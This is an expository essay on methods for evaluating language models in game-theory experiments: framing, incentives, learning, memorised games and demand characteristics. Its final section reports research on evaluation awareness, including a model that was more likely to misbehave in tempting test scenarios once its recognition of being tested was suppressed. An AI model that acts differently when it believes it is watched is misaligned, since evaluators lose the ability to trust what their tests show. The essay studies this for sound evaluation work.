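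Wording alone should not be credited with the whole difference between the two benchmarks. Tewolde and colleagues told their models to maximise their own points, while the weapons story mentions accidental escalation and moral costs. The risk to people who could die in such an accident may affect a model's choice, even though those people are not players and have no payoffs in the table. Two human annotators agreed on the type of game in 26 of 30 scenarios, which shows that readers can usually recognise the intended structure, but other details in the story could still influence what a model chooses.

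### New wording and new rules

Framing changes how a game is described, but not its players, actions, information or payoffs. Letting players send messages changes the rules. Suppose two players of the prisoner's dilemma can first send each other one of two words. A strategy must now specify which word to send and whether to cooperate or defect after each word the other player might send, so each player has eight strategies instead of two.

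Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, tested the effect of communication in a four-player stag hunt, a game in which hunting together gives the highest payoff if everyone takes part, but hunting alone is safer. With four different models in each group, cooperation rose from 0 to 96.7 per cent when players could send a one-word message. This increase is larger than any of the framing effects Ye and colleagues found, but it is consistent with equilibrium theory. A joint hunt and four separate hunts are both equilibria, and a message can help players settle on the better one.

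In a single prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a promise that nobody enforces leaves defection dominant. A penalty for breaking promises changes the payoffs and can make cooperation the better choice. Evans (1964) tested these conditions on human players and found that they cooperated most when promises were enforceable and least when they could not make promises.

A rule change can increase cooperation without leaving the players better off. Madmoun and Lahlou also used a public goods game in which players could pay to punish one another. When the fund multiplied contributions by 1.6, letting players exchange messages raised the contribution rate from 48 to 71 per cent, but average earnings fell from 184 to 128 tokens. Players who signalled that they would cooperate became targets for exploitation and punishment. With a multiplier of 4, everyone contributed after exchanging messages, and earnings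 rose from 458 to 480.

An evaluator can avoid confusing a change in framing with a change in the game by writing out the players, actions, information and payoffs for each version of a prompt. If only one version gives the number of rounds or shows the partner's record, the comparison does not isolate framing.

### Sampling the wording

One reply is that no wording is neutral. A bare table may remind a model of textbook exercises, colours have associations, and a model given no goal may supply its own. If every presentation influences play, an evaluator cannot remove that influence to find the model's true cooperation rate.

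The reply is correct, but researchers can still measure how behaviour varies across wordings. They can write many versions, choose some at random and treat the wording as another source of variation. This affects how many wordings and games they should use. Suppose a model's average cooperation rate has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between wordings, and single games with the same wording have a standard deviation of 30. If *N* games are divided equally among *F* wordings, the standard error of the overall average is √(20²/*F* + 30²/*N*).

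| How the evaluator uses 120 games | Standard error, points |
|---|---|
| 1 wording, 120 games | 20.2 |
| 4 wordings, 30 games each | 10.4 |
| 24 wordings, 5 games each | 4.9 |

With only one wording, running more games would barely reduce the error.

To study the effect of payoffs, the evaluator should combine every wording with every set of payoffs, called a crossed design. In this invented example, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each player 1, and a lone cooperator gets 0. Only the payoff for defecting against a cooperator varies. Each cell shows the percentage of games in which the model cooperates.

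| Wording | Defector gets 4 | Defector gets 5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare payoffs | 30 | 10 | −20 |
| Two firms setting prices | 40 | 25 | −15 |
| Two states limiting weapons | 65 | 45 | −20 |
| Neighbours sharing a well | 85 | 80 | −5 |
| **Average** | **55** | **40** | **−15** |

No row gives the model's real cooperation rate, but a larger reward for defecting reduces cooperation in all four. An evaluator who had tested the smaller reward only with bare payoffs and the larger one only with the story about neighbours would have seen cooperation rise from 30 to 80 per cent and concluded that a larger reward increases it. The crossed design also shows that the model responds less to payoffs in the story about neighbours, which the average does not show.

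The evaluator still has to choose which wordings to sample. For a model that will negotiate purchases, a varied set of purchase negotiations is more useful than an even mixture of scenarios about firms, states and neighbours. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) compares several framings of one payoff matrix, but a model that is stable across those framings could still behave differently in a purchase negotiation. The evaluator should therefore publish each prompt and its result, so that readers with a different use in mind can give more weight to the wordings closest to it.

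## Whether players understood the game or were still learning it

Players' choices may change with the wording because they misunderstand some of the versions. Many departures from equilibrium may likewise be beginners' errors that clearer instructions or more practice would remove. Cooperation in Dal Bó's one-round games fell sharply as his students gained experience, which seems to support this explanation, but the students may have understood the payoffs from the start and learned only that other people defect. Confusion and generosity both produce cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, so the effect of practice is easier to see in a game where generosity matters less.

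### Practice with the payoffs in view

In a zero-sum game, the players have no joint gain to cooperate for. The numbers in this invented example are what Column pays Row.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 9 | −3 | −1 |
| **Row 2** | −2 | 5 | −2 |
| **Row 3** | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The row player can rule out a loss only by choosing Row 3, and the column player only by choosing Column 3. If both do so, neither can gain by changing alone, so this is the equilibrium.

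In *Human behavior in a strictly determined 3 × 3 matrix game* (1960), Lieberman had 30 students play a game of this kind many times. According to Colman's *Abstract and Lifelike Experimental Games* (1979), about half of them settled on the equilibrium choice after 10 to 125 rounds and made it every time from then on. Colman also reports that 94 per cent of the students made the equilibrium choice in the last 20 rounds, but 94 per cent of 30 is not a whole number, so the figure is probably the share of choices. Students explained many of their late departures from the equilibrium choice as attempts to relieve boredom.

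This is close to the strongest evidence for the view that practice removes errors, but the students could see the payoffs, and the equilibrium choice stayed the same in every round.

Even in this kind of game, departing from equilibrium can be a good choice. If Column picks at random in the example, Row 1 earns an average of 1.67 a round and Row 3 earns 1. Colman describes an experiment by Brayer (1964) in which 100 students played 90 three-by-three games, three times each. They made the equilibrium choice 92 per cent of the time against an opponent who also made it, and 20 per cent of the time against one who chose at random. Another choice earned more against the random opponent, so an experimenter who counted departures as errors would have underrated the students' play.

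Practice has less effect when the equilibrium requires players to randomise. In another of Lieberman's experiments, some students played 300 rounds of a two-by-two game against an experimenter who used the equilibrium probabilities throughout, and none of them came close to playing their own equilibrium probabilities. Colman points out that in such a game every choice earns the same on average against that opponent. The students therefore had no reason to change how they played.

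### Flood's simulated rat

Flood studied players who could not see the payoffs. In *On Game-Learning Theory and Some Decision-Making Experiments*, a 1952 RAND paper published in 1954, he used Bush and Mosteller's model of how rats learn. The simulated player, which Flood called the "stat-rat", chooses each option with some probability and adjusts that probability after seeing the result. With the values he took from the rat experiments, the probability *p* of an option changes as follows when the stat-rat chooses it.

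- If the option pays, its probability becomes 0.89*p* + 0.10.
- If it does not pay, its probability becomes 0.99*p*.

An option with a probability of 0.10 therefore rises to 0.189 after a win but falls only to 0.099 after a loss. If it wins every time, its probability levels off at 0.10/0.11, or about 0.91. The remaining 0.09 is the probability of "thinking", Flood's term for a step in which the stat-rat makes no choice.

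In one game, the stat-rat faced nine options, each with a fixed chance of winning. Flood ran ten simulations of 200 steps each. By the end of nine runs, the stat-rat chose the best option with a probability of about 0.9, and its expected win rate was 93 per cent. By the end of the other run, it chose a poor option with about the same probability, and its expected win rate was only 36 per cent. Wins raise an option's probability much more than losses lower it, so a few lucky early wins can probably make the stat-rat keep choosing a poor option.

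Settled play late in a game therefore does not show that a player has found the best option. All ten runs looked equally settled at the end, and an observer who saw only the final choices could not have identified the bad run.

Two experts in the relevant mathematics played a different nine-option game and settled on the best choice after 133 and 204 plays. Flood thought a statistician would certainly beat the stat-rat, and he doubted that a model of this type would adequately describe human learning.

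Flood also questioned whether apparent failures to learn were really failures. In *The Influence of Environmental Non-Stationarity in a Sequential Decision-Making Experiment* (1952), he recalls a talk by the psychologist W. K. Estes about people who chose repeatedly between two options. One option was rewarded half the time and the other never was, but people kept choosing both. Game theorists in the audience called this irrational, and Flood gave two replies.

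First, the subjects might want something other than the highest average score. One of Flood's subjects said her only hope of a perfect score was to choose the less promising option on exactly the occasions when it would be the right choice. Second, the subjects might suspect that the chances were changing or followed a pattern. Someone who always makes the same choice can't discover a pattern in the other option.

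Flood had stressed to his own subjects that the chances were fixed, while Estes apparently had not. Flood then ran a small pilot experiment without stressing this. One subject kept trying both options on most of his boards and said he was convinced there was a pattern. The other results were hard to interpret, and Flood wanted a much larger and better experiment before drawing conclusions. His second reply still matters for any repeated game, because a choice that looks like an error may be a sensible way to test a false belief.

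### Playing without knowing the game

Sidowski and colleagues went further in 1956 by not telling players that there was another player. As Colman describes it, two people sat in separate cubicles and repeatedly chose between two buttons. One button gave the other person a point, and the second gave them an electric shock. Pairs still tended to settle into rewarding each other.

A simple rule could produce this result. Suppose both people press at the same time, repeat their choice after receiving a point and change it after a shock. If each shocks the other, both change, and from then on both give points. If only one gives a shock, the person who receives it changes to the shock button, while the other, who received a point, gives another shock. Both have now received shocks, so both change to giving points. Whatever they choose in the first round, both give points by the third.

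The subjects may not have followed this rule exactly, but it shows how players can reach stable cooperation without trust, generosity or any idea that they are in a game. They start by guessing and end up choosing based on what happened to them after they pressed each button.

In other experiments, players who practiced without information did not reach even simple equilibria. Atkinson and Suppes's *Analysis of Two Person Game Situations* (1958) reports on players who saw neither the payoffs nor the other player's choices. Colman adds that 120 students took part for 200 rounds and that some had a dominant action. Even those students' average choices were far from the theory's solution. But Atkinson and Suppes argued that the players should not have seen themselves as playing a known two-by-two game, because they faced a long series of decisions against an unknown opponent, for which the best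 strategy is hard to calculate. The players' last-round choices are therefore better evidence of how people learn from rewards than of whether they accept the reasoning behind equilibrium.

In a later experiment, Suppes and Atkinson showed the payoffs to some players and withheld them from others. The players who did not see the payoffs behaved much as a theory of learning from rewards predicted. Those who saw them departed from that prediction, but did not necessarily move closer to equilibrium.

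Shubik's results in *Some Experimental Non-Zero Sum Games with Lack of Information About the Rules* (1962) were more favourable to equilibrium. He gave six simple games to a class of Yale seniors, compared their choices with four proposed solutions, and thought the results lent weight to non-cooperative equilibrium. This may be because players with incomplete information have trouble identifying an outcome that is fair or best for everyone, so they look after themselves. If so, equilibrium play in the first round can come from knowing too little, and players may move away from it as they learn more about the game.

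Early rounds of the prisoner's dilemma are harder to interpret. Colman notes that people typically start by cooperating slightly more than half the time, which could reflect goodwill or a failure to understand the payoffs. Cooperation then declines, which could mean that players are losing trust or beginning to understand the game. But in Rapoport and Chammah's long experiments cooperation later recovered, usually to more than half of choices by round 300, which should not have happened if early cooperation were only an error that practice removes.

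### Quizzing language models on the rules

An experimenter can question a language model about the game at every round, which would tire a human player. Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) did this in *Nicer Than Humans* with Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, all now several generations old. They asked about the rules (such as the lowest possible payoff), the history of play (such as a player's move in round 5) and the totals so far. The models mostly answered 80 to 100 per cent of each kind of question correctly.

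The researchers had revised the prompt until Llama 2 did well. In an earlier version, the model had to add up the points itself and often got the totals wrong, so they put the running totals in the prompt. This was a sensible fix, but the question about totals then tested whether the model could find a number rather than calculate it.

Llama 2 also played a hundred-round prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that always defected. After about five to ten rounds, it was defecting consistently. It kept defecting if the prompt showed only the last ten rounds, but with the full history it soon began to cooperate again, and after round 50 it cooperated every time. Llama 3 kept defecting with either prompt.

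Llama 2 probably had trouble using a long record. A wish to be kind could explain why a model cooperates with a constant defector, but not why the cooperation disappears when the prompt is shorter. Fontana and colleagues chose the ten-round window for their main experiments because it gave the result they expected. That makes the later games easier to interpret, but it also means they partly selected the set-up for sensible play.

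In the main experiments, the opponent cooperated at random with a fixed probability, whatever the model did, so defecting always earned more. Llama 2 still cooperated often when that probability was high. It may have been reciprocating, or it may have been playing as if defection would provoke retaliation. The quiz could not show which, because it had no question about whether the opponent would react.

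### What a model believes and what it plays

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) measured models' beliefs and choices separately. They generated two-player games with two actions and random payoffs between 0 and 10, along with a record of up to 30 earlier rounds. The opponent chose action A with a fixed probability that the model could estimate from the record. Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B had to give their next move as a single letter.

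The researchers measured the model's beliefs by asking it to state the opponent's probabilities and by training a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates those probabilities from the numbers inside the model just before it answers. They then calculated which action would have earned the most if the belief were correct.

In about 95 per cent of games, the best reply to the belief the probe decoded would have earned more than the model's own play. This figure counts even tiny gains, which arise whenever a model gives some probability to the worse action, so the size of the loss is more informative. If choosing at random earned 5 points a round and the best possible play earned 6, Llama's play would earn 5.34 and the best reply to its decoded belief would earn 5.98.

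One objection is that the probe may find information that the model never uses. A similar formula trained only on the visible record estimated the opponent's probabilities almost as well, so the probe does not show that the model had worked out those probabilities. But Sobotka and colleagues found the same pattern in the models' stated beliefs. The models could often report something useful about the opponent and then fail to act on it.

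Part of the failure came from Llama's preference for the option labelled A. When the best reply was called A, Llama often gave it a probability above 0.9, but when it was called B, the probability was much lower and varied widely. Listing B first did not remove the preference for A. Stating the decoded belief in the prompt reduced this bias but did not reliably raise payoffs.

Good play did not require an accurate belief either. In a version with two possible types of opponent, each with its own payoffs, Llama chose the best reply 94 per cent of the time in the condition where the probe was worst at identifying the opponent's type. Llama may have responded directly to the opponent's past moves. An evaluator who saw only its choices could have concluded that it had identified the type.

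Newer models do better. Best replies to GPT-5.4 mini's stated beliefs would have raised its expected payoff in only 8.5 per cent of two-action games, but in 28.1 per cent of three-action games. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing before answering, showed little of the letter bias. The large gap in the open models is therefore not a good measure of current systems, especially those that can reason before answering.

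### Adapting to an opponent and practising a game

Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, tested learning by changing the opponent's strategy partway through a repeated prisoner's dilemma. According to their table, the model took an average of 3.7 rounds to recover and people took 5.4. Only ten people took part, and the paper's introduction contradicts the table by calling the model slower.

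The other figures are also doubtful. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who cooperates in 66.8 per cent of rounds can average at most 3.66 points, even if the opponent always cooperates. The table reports that cooperation rate for the model alongside an average of 4.01 points. Both figures can be right only if they cover different rounds.

Recovery is also a poor measure of learning here. Singh and colleagues describe cooperation falling when a cooperative opponent starts to defect, then slowly rising again. If the opponent keeps defecting whatever the model does, the model loses points by cooperating again, as Llama 2 did. Counting the rounds until the model makes the best reply to the new strategy would be a better test.

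Even a well-measured adjustment of this kind differs from the practice that Lieberman's or Dal Bó's students had. The model adjusts to one opponent, and the adjustment disappears when the program clears the history. A model in its fiftieth round is therefore closer to a person at the same point in a first game than to a person who has already played many games.

A longer record can also make a model's play worse. Sobotka and colleagues compared each change in a model's beliefs with the change that probability theory required. By round 10 of the two-action games, the correlation between the two had fallen to less than half its initial value for internal beliefs, and the models were reacting too weakly to new moves. The correlation also fell for the stated beliefs of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but more slowly. An evaluator therefore can't assume that the last rounds show how a model plays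 once it has understood the game.

### Telling a mistake from a preference

Quiz questions are more useful when the answers bear directly on the choice. Besides asking for the lowest payoff, an evaluator can ask which action would earn the model more if the opponent cooperated 80 per cent of the time, and whether the opponent's next move depends on the model's. The evaluator should ask these questions in separate copies of the conversation, because answering them can change how the model plays, as it did with GPT-4 in the Battle of the Sexes.

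The evaluator can then change one feature of the game at a time. Suppose cooperation is labelled A, and a model keeps cooperating with an opponent that always defects. The evaluator can use two changes to distinguish between three possible reasons for the model's behavior.

| Why the model cooperates | If the prompt says the opponent will always defect | If A and B trade places |
|---|---|---|
| It expects the opponent to start cooperating | It defects | It still cooperates |
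| It favours the letter A | It still cooperates | It defects |
| It values the other player's payoff | It still cooperates | It still cooperates |

The last row also fits a model that ignores the payoffs. Adding a game in which cooperating lowers both players' payoffs would expose such a model, since a model that gives weight to the other player's payoff has no reason to cooperate there.

The evaluator can also show the model what each action would earn both players and let it choose again. If the model changes its answer, the first was probably a mistake, while an answer it keeps is more likely a preference. The offer to reconsider can itself suggest that the first answer was wrong, so the evaluator should make it whether the model cooperated or defected. If models switch from defection as readily as from cooperation, they are probably responding to the offer and not to the payoffs.

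## What players were trying to achieve and whether they recognised the test

A player who understands a game and keeps making an unprofitable choice may want something other than the payoff in the table. Economists worried about this before the first laboratory tests of game theory, and they came to rely on paying people according to their choices. Researchers can't pay a language model this way, because it receives its points only as text. Its training data may also have included the game, or it may recognise the test, and either could affect how it plays.

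### Paying people for their choices

In 1931 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone asked people to choose between imaginary bundles of clothing, such as eight hats and eight pairs of shoes or six hats and nine pairs. A person's choices about hats and shoes and about hats and coats predicted their choices about shoes and coats fairly well. According to Roth, W. Allen Wallis and Milton Friedman objected in 1942 that they doubted people in such an artificial situation could know what they would really choose. People would then answer systematically and in good faith, but the results would be plausible and spurious. If so, Thurstone's prediction was weak evidence of their real preferences, because people who made up a rule to get through the questionnaire would also answer consistently.

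Later experimenters tried to give the choices real consequences. Rousseas and Hart (1951) had people choose among breakfasts of eggs and bacon and told them they would have to eat everything they chose, although Roth suspects that nobody cooked the breakfasts. MacCrimmon and Toda (1969) gave people no money until they had eaten the French pastries they had chosen. Mosteller and Nogee (1951) offered gambles for cash, estimated from each person's choices what extra money was worth to them, and used the estimates to predict choices in more complicated gambles. The predictions were right in direction but less accurate than Mosteller and Nogee had hoped.

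By the end of the 1950s, many economists were paying subjects according to their results, and in 1993 Roth described unpaid experiments in economics journals as extremely rare. But Wallis and Friedman went too far when they called hypothetical answers valueless. Experimenters found several patterns of choice using imaginary rewards and later reproduced them with real ones.

In bargaining experiments published in 1960, Sidney Siegel and Lawrence Fouraker studied the effect of payment. A buyer and a seller negotiated a price and a quantity, and each had a table showing their own profit for every combination. The quantity largely determined how much the pair could earn together, and the price determined how they split it. Bargainers never learned whom they were facing, so they could not be influenced by friendship or reputation, as Alchian and Williams may have been.

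Siegel and Fouraker compared pairs in which each person knew only their own profits, one person knew both people's profits, or both did. With more information, pairs more often agreed on the efficient quantity, at which neither could earn more without the other earning less. They also more often chose a price that gave them equal profits. The extra information therefore helped players find the best deal, but it also let them aim for equal profits.

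Even so, many agreements missed the efficient quantity. Siegel and Fouraker noticed that a near miss cost very little in their first tables. If the best quantity earned a pair $10.80 and the next best earned $10.60, more haggling could gain each person about 10 cents but risked losing a deal worth over $5 to each of them. They predicted that a larger penalty for near misses would reduce the spread in agreed quantities, and it did when they used new tables.

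Large total earnings are not enough to motivate a player if the alternatives pay nearly the same. Players in the 1950 RAND experiment therefore had little reason to follow the theory, because defecting could gain them as little as half a cent.

### Induced value and lottery tickets

Vernon Smith turned the practice of payment into a theory, which he called induced value, in 1976. An experimenter gives people tokens and promises to buy them back at a stated price. Anyone who prefers more money to less should then treat a token as worth that price, whatever they think of tokens. Smith later set out the conditions for this to work:

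- players always want more of the reward;
- the reward depends on their choices in a way they understand;
- the reward outweighs other concerns, such as boredom or effort;
- players know only their own payoffs, so they cannot compare.

Siegel and Fouraker's first tables probably failed the third condition, and their pairs with full information did not meet the fourth.

Even when players are paid in money, the experimenter does not know their attitude to risk. One person may prefer a certain $8 to an even chance of $20, while another prefers the gamble. Roth and Malouf removed this difficulty in 1979 by having players bargain over lottery tickets. *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (Roth and Schoumaker, 1982) explains the method. A player with 40 per cent of the tickets has a 40 per cent chance of winning a fixed prize and otherwise gets nothing. If winning has a utility of 1 and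 losing a utility of 0, those tickets have a utility of 0.4 whether the player is cautious or bold. The method assumes that people weigh each outcome by its probability, which they do not always do.

The tickets fixed what each player's own winnings were worth, but players still did not behave as the theory predicted. Suppose one player can win $20 and the other $5. An equal split of the tickets gives them expected winnings of $10 and $2.50, while giving the first player 20 per cent of the tickets and the second 80 per cent gives them $4 each. Theories based only on the players' utilities predict the same division whether or not the players know each other's prizes. In Roth and Malouf's experiment, players who knew only their own prize split the tickets almost equally. When both players knew both prizes, agreements moved markedly towards equal expected winnings.

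A wish for fairness could explain this, but in a follow-up experiment with prizes of $20 and $5, the agreements depended mainly on whether the $5 player knew both prizes. If the $20 player's generosity had been the main cause, that player's knowledge should have mattered more. Roth and Schoumaker proposed that the information changed what bargainers expected each other to accept, and showed in a new experiment that people with different expectations obtained different payoffs. An unexpected division may therefore reflect a belief about the other player rather than an unusual goal.

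### Pleasing the experimenter

Subjects may also guess an experiment's purpose and try to serve it. In a 1962 paper, the psychiatrist Martin Orne described his search for a task so pointless that people would refuse to continue. He gave them about 2,000 sheets of additions, took away their watches and told them to keep working until he returned. They were still working after five and a half hours, when the experimenter gave up. People continued for hours even when they had to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces. They assumed the work had a purpose, such as testing their endurance.

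Orne used the term demand characteristics for the cues from which subjects infer what an experimenter expects. These cues can affect experiments with money, such as the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum and the other has no say. The first player cannot be giving to avoid rejection or earn a later favour. But a person who receives money and a form asking how much to give away may conclude that the experimenter expects a gift. When John List and Nicholas Bardsley independently added an option to take money from the other player, fewer people gave anything.

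To find out whether such cues could explain a result, Orne proposed describing the procedure to people who had not gone through it and asking how they would behave. If their answers match the original result, the original subjects could have produced it by guessing the experiment's purpose, though the match does not prove that they did.

### Stakes and goals for a language model

Experimenters disagree about whether a model needs an incentive. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* left out the original human experiment's conversion of points into money, on the grounds that models need no incentive to play. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* changed "points" to "cents" in one game to encourage models to perform well. The model receives nothing in either case, but the word "cents" could prompt it to imitate people playing for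 money.

In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) tested whether a promise of money improves performance. They gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, including sums, Sudoku puzzles and distorted text. Some prompts offered money for each correct answer, and some asked the model to behave like a human participant. Neither change had a detectable effect on accuracy.

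This is good evidence that offering money does not make a model more accurate, but extra effort could not have helped much on these tasks. Models already got every sum right with neutral prompts, and they probably failed three quarters of the Sudoku puzzles because they lacked the ability to solve them. The researchers had also set reasoning effort to high for every model that had that setting. Money might also change which result a player prefers in a game, which accuracy on sums does not measure.

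Experiments on gambles address this question more directly. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing and a guaranteed amount between 5 and 15 tokens. They measured each model's attitude to risk by the guaranteed amount it valued as highly as the gamble. This was 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1, which indicates caution, and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which they count as perfectly neutral on their scale. They also replaced tokens with dollars, computer processors or adjustments to a model's own helpfulness. Many of the newest models treated all of these as numbers to maximise, although Claude Opus 5 was more cautious and more sensitive to context.

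If a model maximises the expected number of points, the points already work like Roth and Malouf's lottery tickets, and an evaluator need not correct for risk. The same result gives reason to doubt that renaming the points creates a real stake, since the model may respond to a thousand processors as it would to a thousand tokens. The result also does not show whether another player's points would affect the model's choices, because the gambles involved no other player.

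Multiplying all the payoffs affects play, but not in the way we would expect if players had a consistent motive. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, players tried to minimise penalties. At the original scale, each player received a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected, while a lone defector received 0 and a lone cooperator 10. If a model values the act of cooperating as much as avoiding 3 points of penalty, it has a reason to cooperate at this scale, because defecting on a cooperator saves only 2 points. With penalties ten times as large, defecting saves 20 points, which far outweighs the 3 points that cooperating is worth to the model. Cooperation should therefore fall as the scale rises.

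Grok 4.20 did the opposite, mostly defecting at the smallest scales and cooperating in up to 91 per cent of its choices at larger ones. GPT-5.4 Nano's cooperation also rose, while Qwen's fell slightly. Many of the small penalties were written as decimals, and the researchers could not separate the effect of a penalty's size from the effect of how it was written. An evaluator could test this by stating the same amount as 0.50 dollars and as 50 cents. If a model plays differently, it is responding to how the amount is written rather than to its value.

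Telling a model what goal to pursue is the closest substitute for induced value, but it can fail badly. In the same experiment, Qwen and Grok cooperated more at every scale when the prompt called them selfish than when it called them cooperative. For Qwen, the difference was 68 percentage points at the larger scales. An evaluator who used the selfish prompt to measure self-interested play would have been measuring the more cooperative condition.

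*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to check whether a model has adopted an assigned goal. The researchers instruct the model to prioritise its own payoff, other players' payoffs, equality or the environment. They estimate how much weight it gives to each from its play in three games, allowing for imperfect choices. If the model has adopted the goal, the goal should also help predict its play in a game left out of the estimate.

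Dictator games give some idea of what models pursue when they are not assigned a goal. Most models in *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) tended towards an equal split, which is more than people usually give. Grok, Gemini and Llama often gave away most of the money. Demand characteristics can explain such gifts, though strategy cannot, because a model's training data includes many accounts of dictator games and its training also rewarded answers that people approved of. Adding the option to take money would be useful here too.

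A model's written reasoning can also suggest what it was trying to achieve. Tewolde and colleagues had a language model sort players' explanations into one or more categories, such as maximising their own payoff, maximising the joint total, beating the other player and conforming to a social norm. These labels are most convincing when the players' choices match them. For example, a model that writes about beating its opponent should defect in Scodel and Minas's game, where defection costs the player money but secures a lead.

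### Famous games and altered ones

A model may repeat what it has read about a game without working out what the payoffs imply. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* tested this by removing familiar features of the prisoner's dilemma step by step. The table shows the percentage of moves on which one player cooperated with a copy of the same model. The models chose without first writing out their reasoning.

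| Prompt | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named game, equilibrium stated | 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Equilibrium no longer stated | 3 | 100 | 100 | 91 |
| Name removed | 51 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Name removed, payoffs rescaled | 100 | 100 | 100 | 89 |
| Actions renamed Circle and Square | 72 | 52 | 36 | 47 |

Stating the equilibrium in the prompt had little effect, which removes one doubt about the original results. The words "cooperate" and "defect" affected the three larger models far more than the name of the game did. The small model defected almost constantly, which looked like equilibrium play, but it stopped doing so once the prompt no longer presented the famous game.

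Random choice would also produce the cooperation rates near 50 per cent in the last row, so they do not show that the larger models began to follow the payoffs. The researchers therefore generated 48 new games with neutral labels. Qwen2.5-72B came close to an equilibrium in 42 per cent of them and Llama-3-70B in none. The familiar words had produced a stable habit, and without them these models, which are now old, showed little general skill.

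A stricter test changes the payoffs so that the familiar answer is wrong. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, did this with twelve small open models. In one version of the ultimatum game, a responder who rejected an offer received 40 points instead of nothing. A player who wants the most points should then reject offers below 40 and accept offers above 40. Only the one model trained to reason set its threshold correctly. Qwen3-32B began rejecting offers up to 30, which is about the threshold people usually have in the ordinary game, but accepted 33 and 37. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, including offers of 10.

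Bin Tareaf also made cooperation the dominant strategy in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Qwen3-32B cooperated in the first nine rounds but defected in the last in 32 per cent of cases. It seems to have followed the usual pattern of defecting in the last round, even though defecting no longer gave it a higher score.

Newly generated games avoid memorised solutions, because no strategy guide for them is likely to exist. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that creates two-player betting games with hidden cards by varying the deck, the order of betting, the side bets and the conditions for moving from one stage to another. One game uses eight cards and lets players peek at an opponent's card at the risk of paying a chip. In that game, a final hand gains 3 points for a pair of jacks and loses 3 for each king.

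The researchers tried 12,351 candidates, kept the 2,000 that passed their playability tests, and chose 50 that differed widely. Twelve models played over 40,000 matches. Each pair of models played every deal twice, swapping seats, so neither benefited from better cards. GPT-6 Astra finished first, although its lead over the next three models was within the margin of error, and Llama 3.3 70B finished far behind.

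The researchers could calculate an equilibrium for 27 of the games. Five frontier models broke even against it, while the three weakest lost an average of 0.88 chips a deal. In 99.1 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's decisions, no other action would have done better. Strong models can therefore play well in games they have never seen, unlike the older models in the 48 generated games.

The ranking also predicted results in six further games, including a market and a negotiation, with a correlation of 0.95. It remained a good predictor after the researchers allowed for the models' general ability. How closely a game reproduced the ranking did not depend on how much it resembled two well-known forms of simplified poker. It might have done so if the leading models owed their success to remembered poker strategy.

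The 50 betting games are zero-sum, so they cannot show why a model cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma. The prompts told models to maximise their expected chips, and neither player could help the other without losing chips. Generated games in which both players can gain would test motive better.

### Knowing the game without changing the choice

Recognising a game need not affect how a model plays it. Someone who has read about the prisoner's dilemma may still defect because they understand the argument for defecting. Bin Tareaf asked each model, outside the game, whether it could name the experiment from its instructions. The answers did not predict any of the behaviour he measured. Twelve models are too few to rule out a modest relationship, but the result is evidence against treating recognition as proof of memorised play.

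*Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) reports a similar result for centipede games, in which two players take turns choosing whether to end the game by taking the larger share of a growing sum or let it continue. Choices differed more between models than between blinded and unblinded prompts.

Bin Tareaf's experience shows how easily a researcher can mistake another cue for memory. In a game where 24 copies of a model had to agree on a name, the copies of several models agreed from the first interaction. He first took this as a sign that they were reproducing a known experiment, but every copy had seen the names in the same order. When he shuffled the list separately for each copy, most models still reached agreement, but they took longer, settling on a name through repeated play.

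### Knowing that it is a test

A model can also recognise an evaluation without recognising the game. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used linear probes on six models to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones. In all six, the probe scored above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The paper also describes an outside evaluator who declined to assess a frontier model for misalignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

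As with the probes of models' beliefs about their opponents, a good score does not show that the model uses the information. Explicit remarks about being tested are more direct evidence, but *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found them extremely rare in its tests. It treats the count as a lower bound because a model may notice a test without mentioning it.

That paper also cites evidence that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour. Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal numbers to suppress signs that it recognised a test. In some cases the model then became more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. Those scenarios were not strategic games, so the effect on cooperation could differ.

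It is hard to predict even whether recognising a test will make a model cooperate more or less. A prompt that describes payoffs and another player is plainly artificial, so a capable model will often realise it is being tested. It may cooperate to look trustworthy if it thinks the test is about safety, or defect because textbooks give that answer if it thinks the test is about reasoning. An evaluator can easily apply Orne's method here by showing the prompt to separate copies of the model, asking them what the experimenter is studying and what result the experimenter expects, and comparing their answers with how other copies play.

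An evaluator can test whether recognition changes play by presenting a famous game in both familiar and unfamiliar wording, and giving each version two sets of payoffs, one that makes defection dominant and one that makes cooperation dominant. Suppose a model cooperates in 90 per cent of familiar games under either set of payoffs. In the unfamiliar version, it cooperates in 20 per cent of games when defection is dominant and 90 per cent when cooperation is. This model can follow the payoffs but doesn't when it recognises the game. If it instead cooperated in half of the unfamiliar games under either set of payoffs, the new wording might only have confused it.

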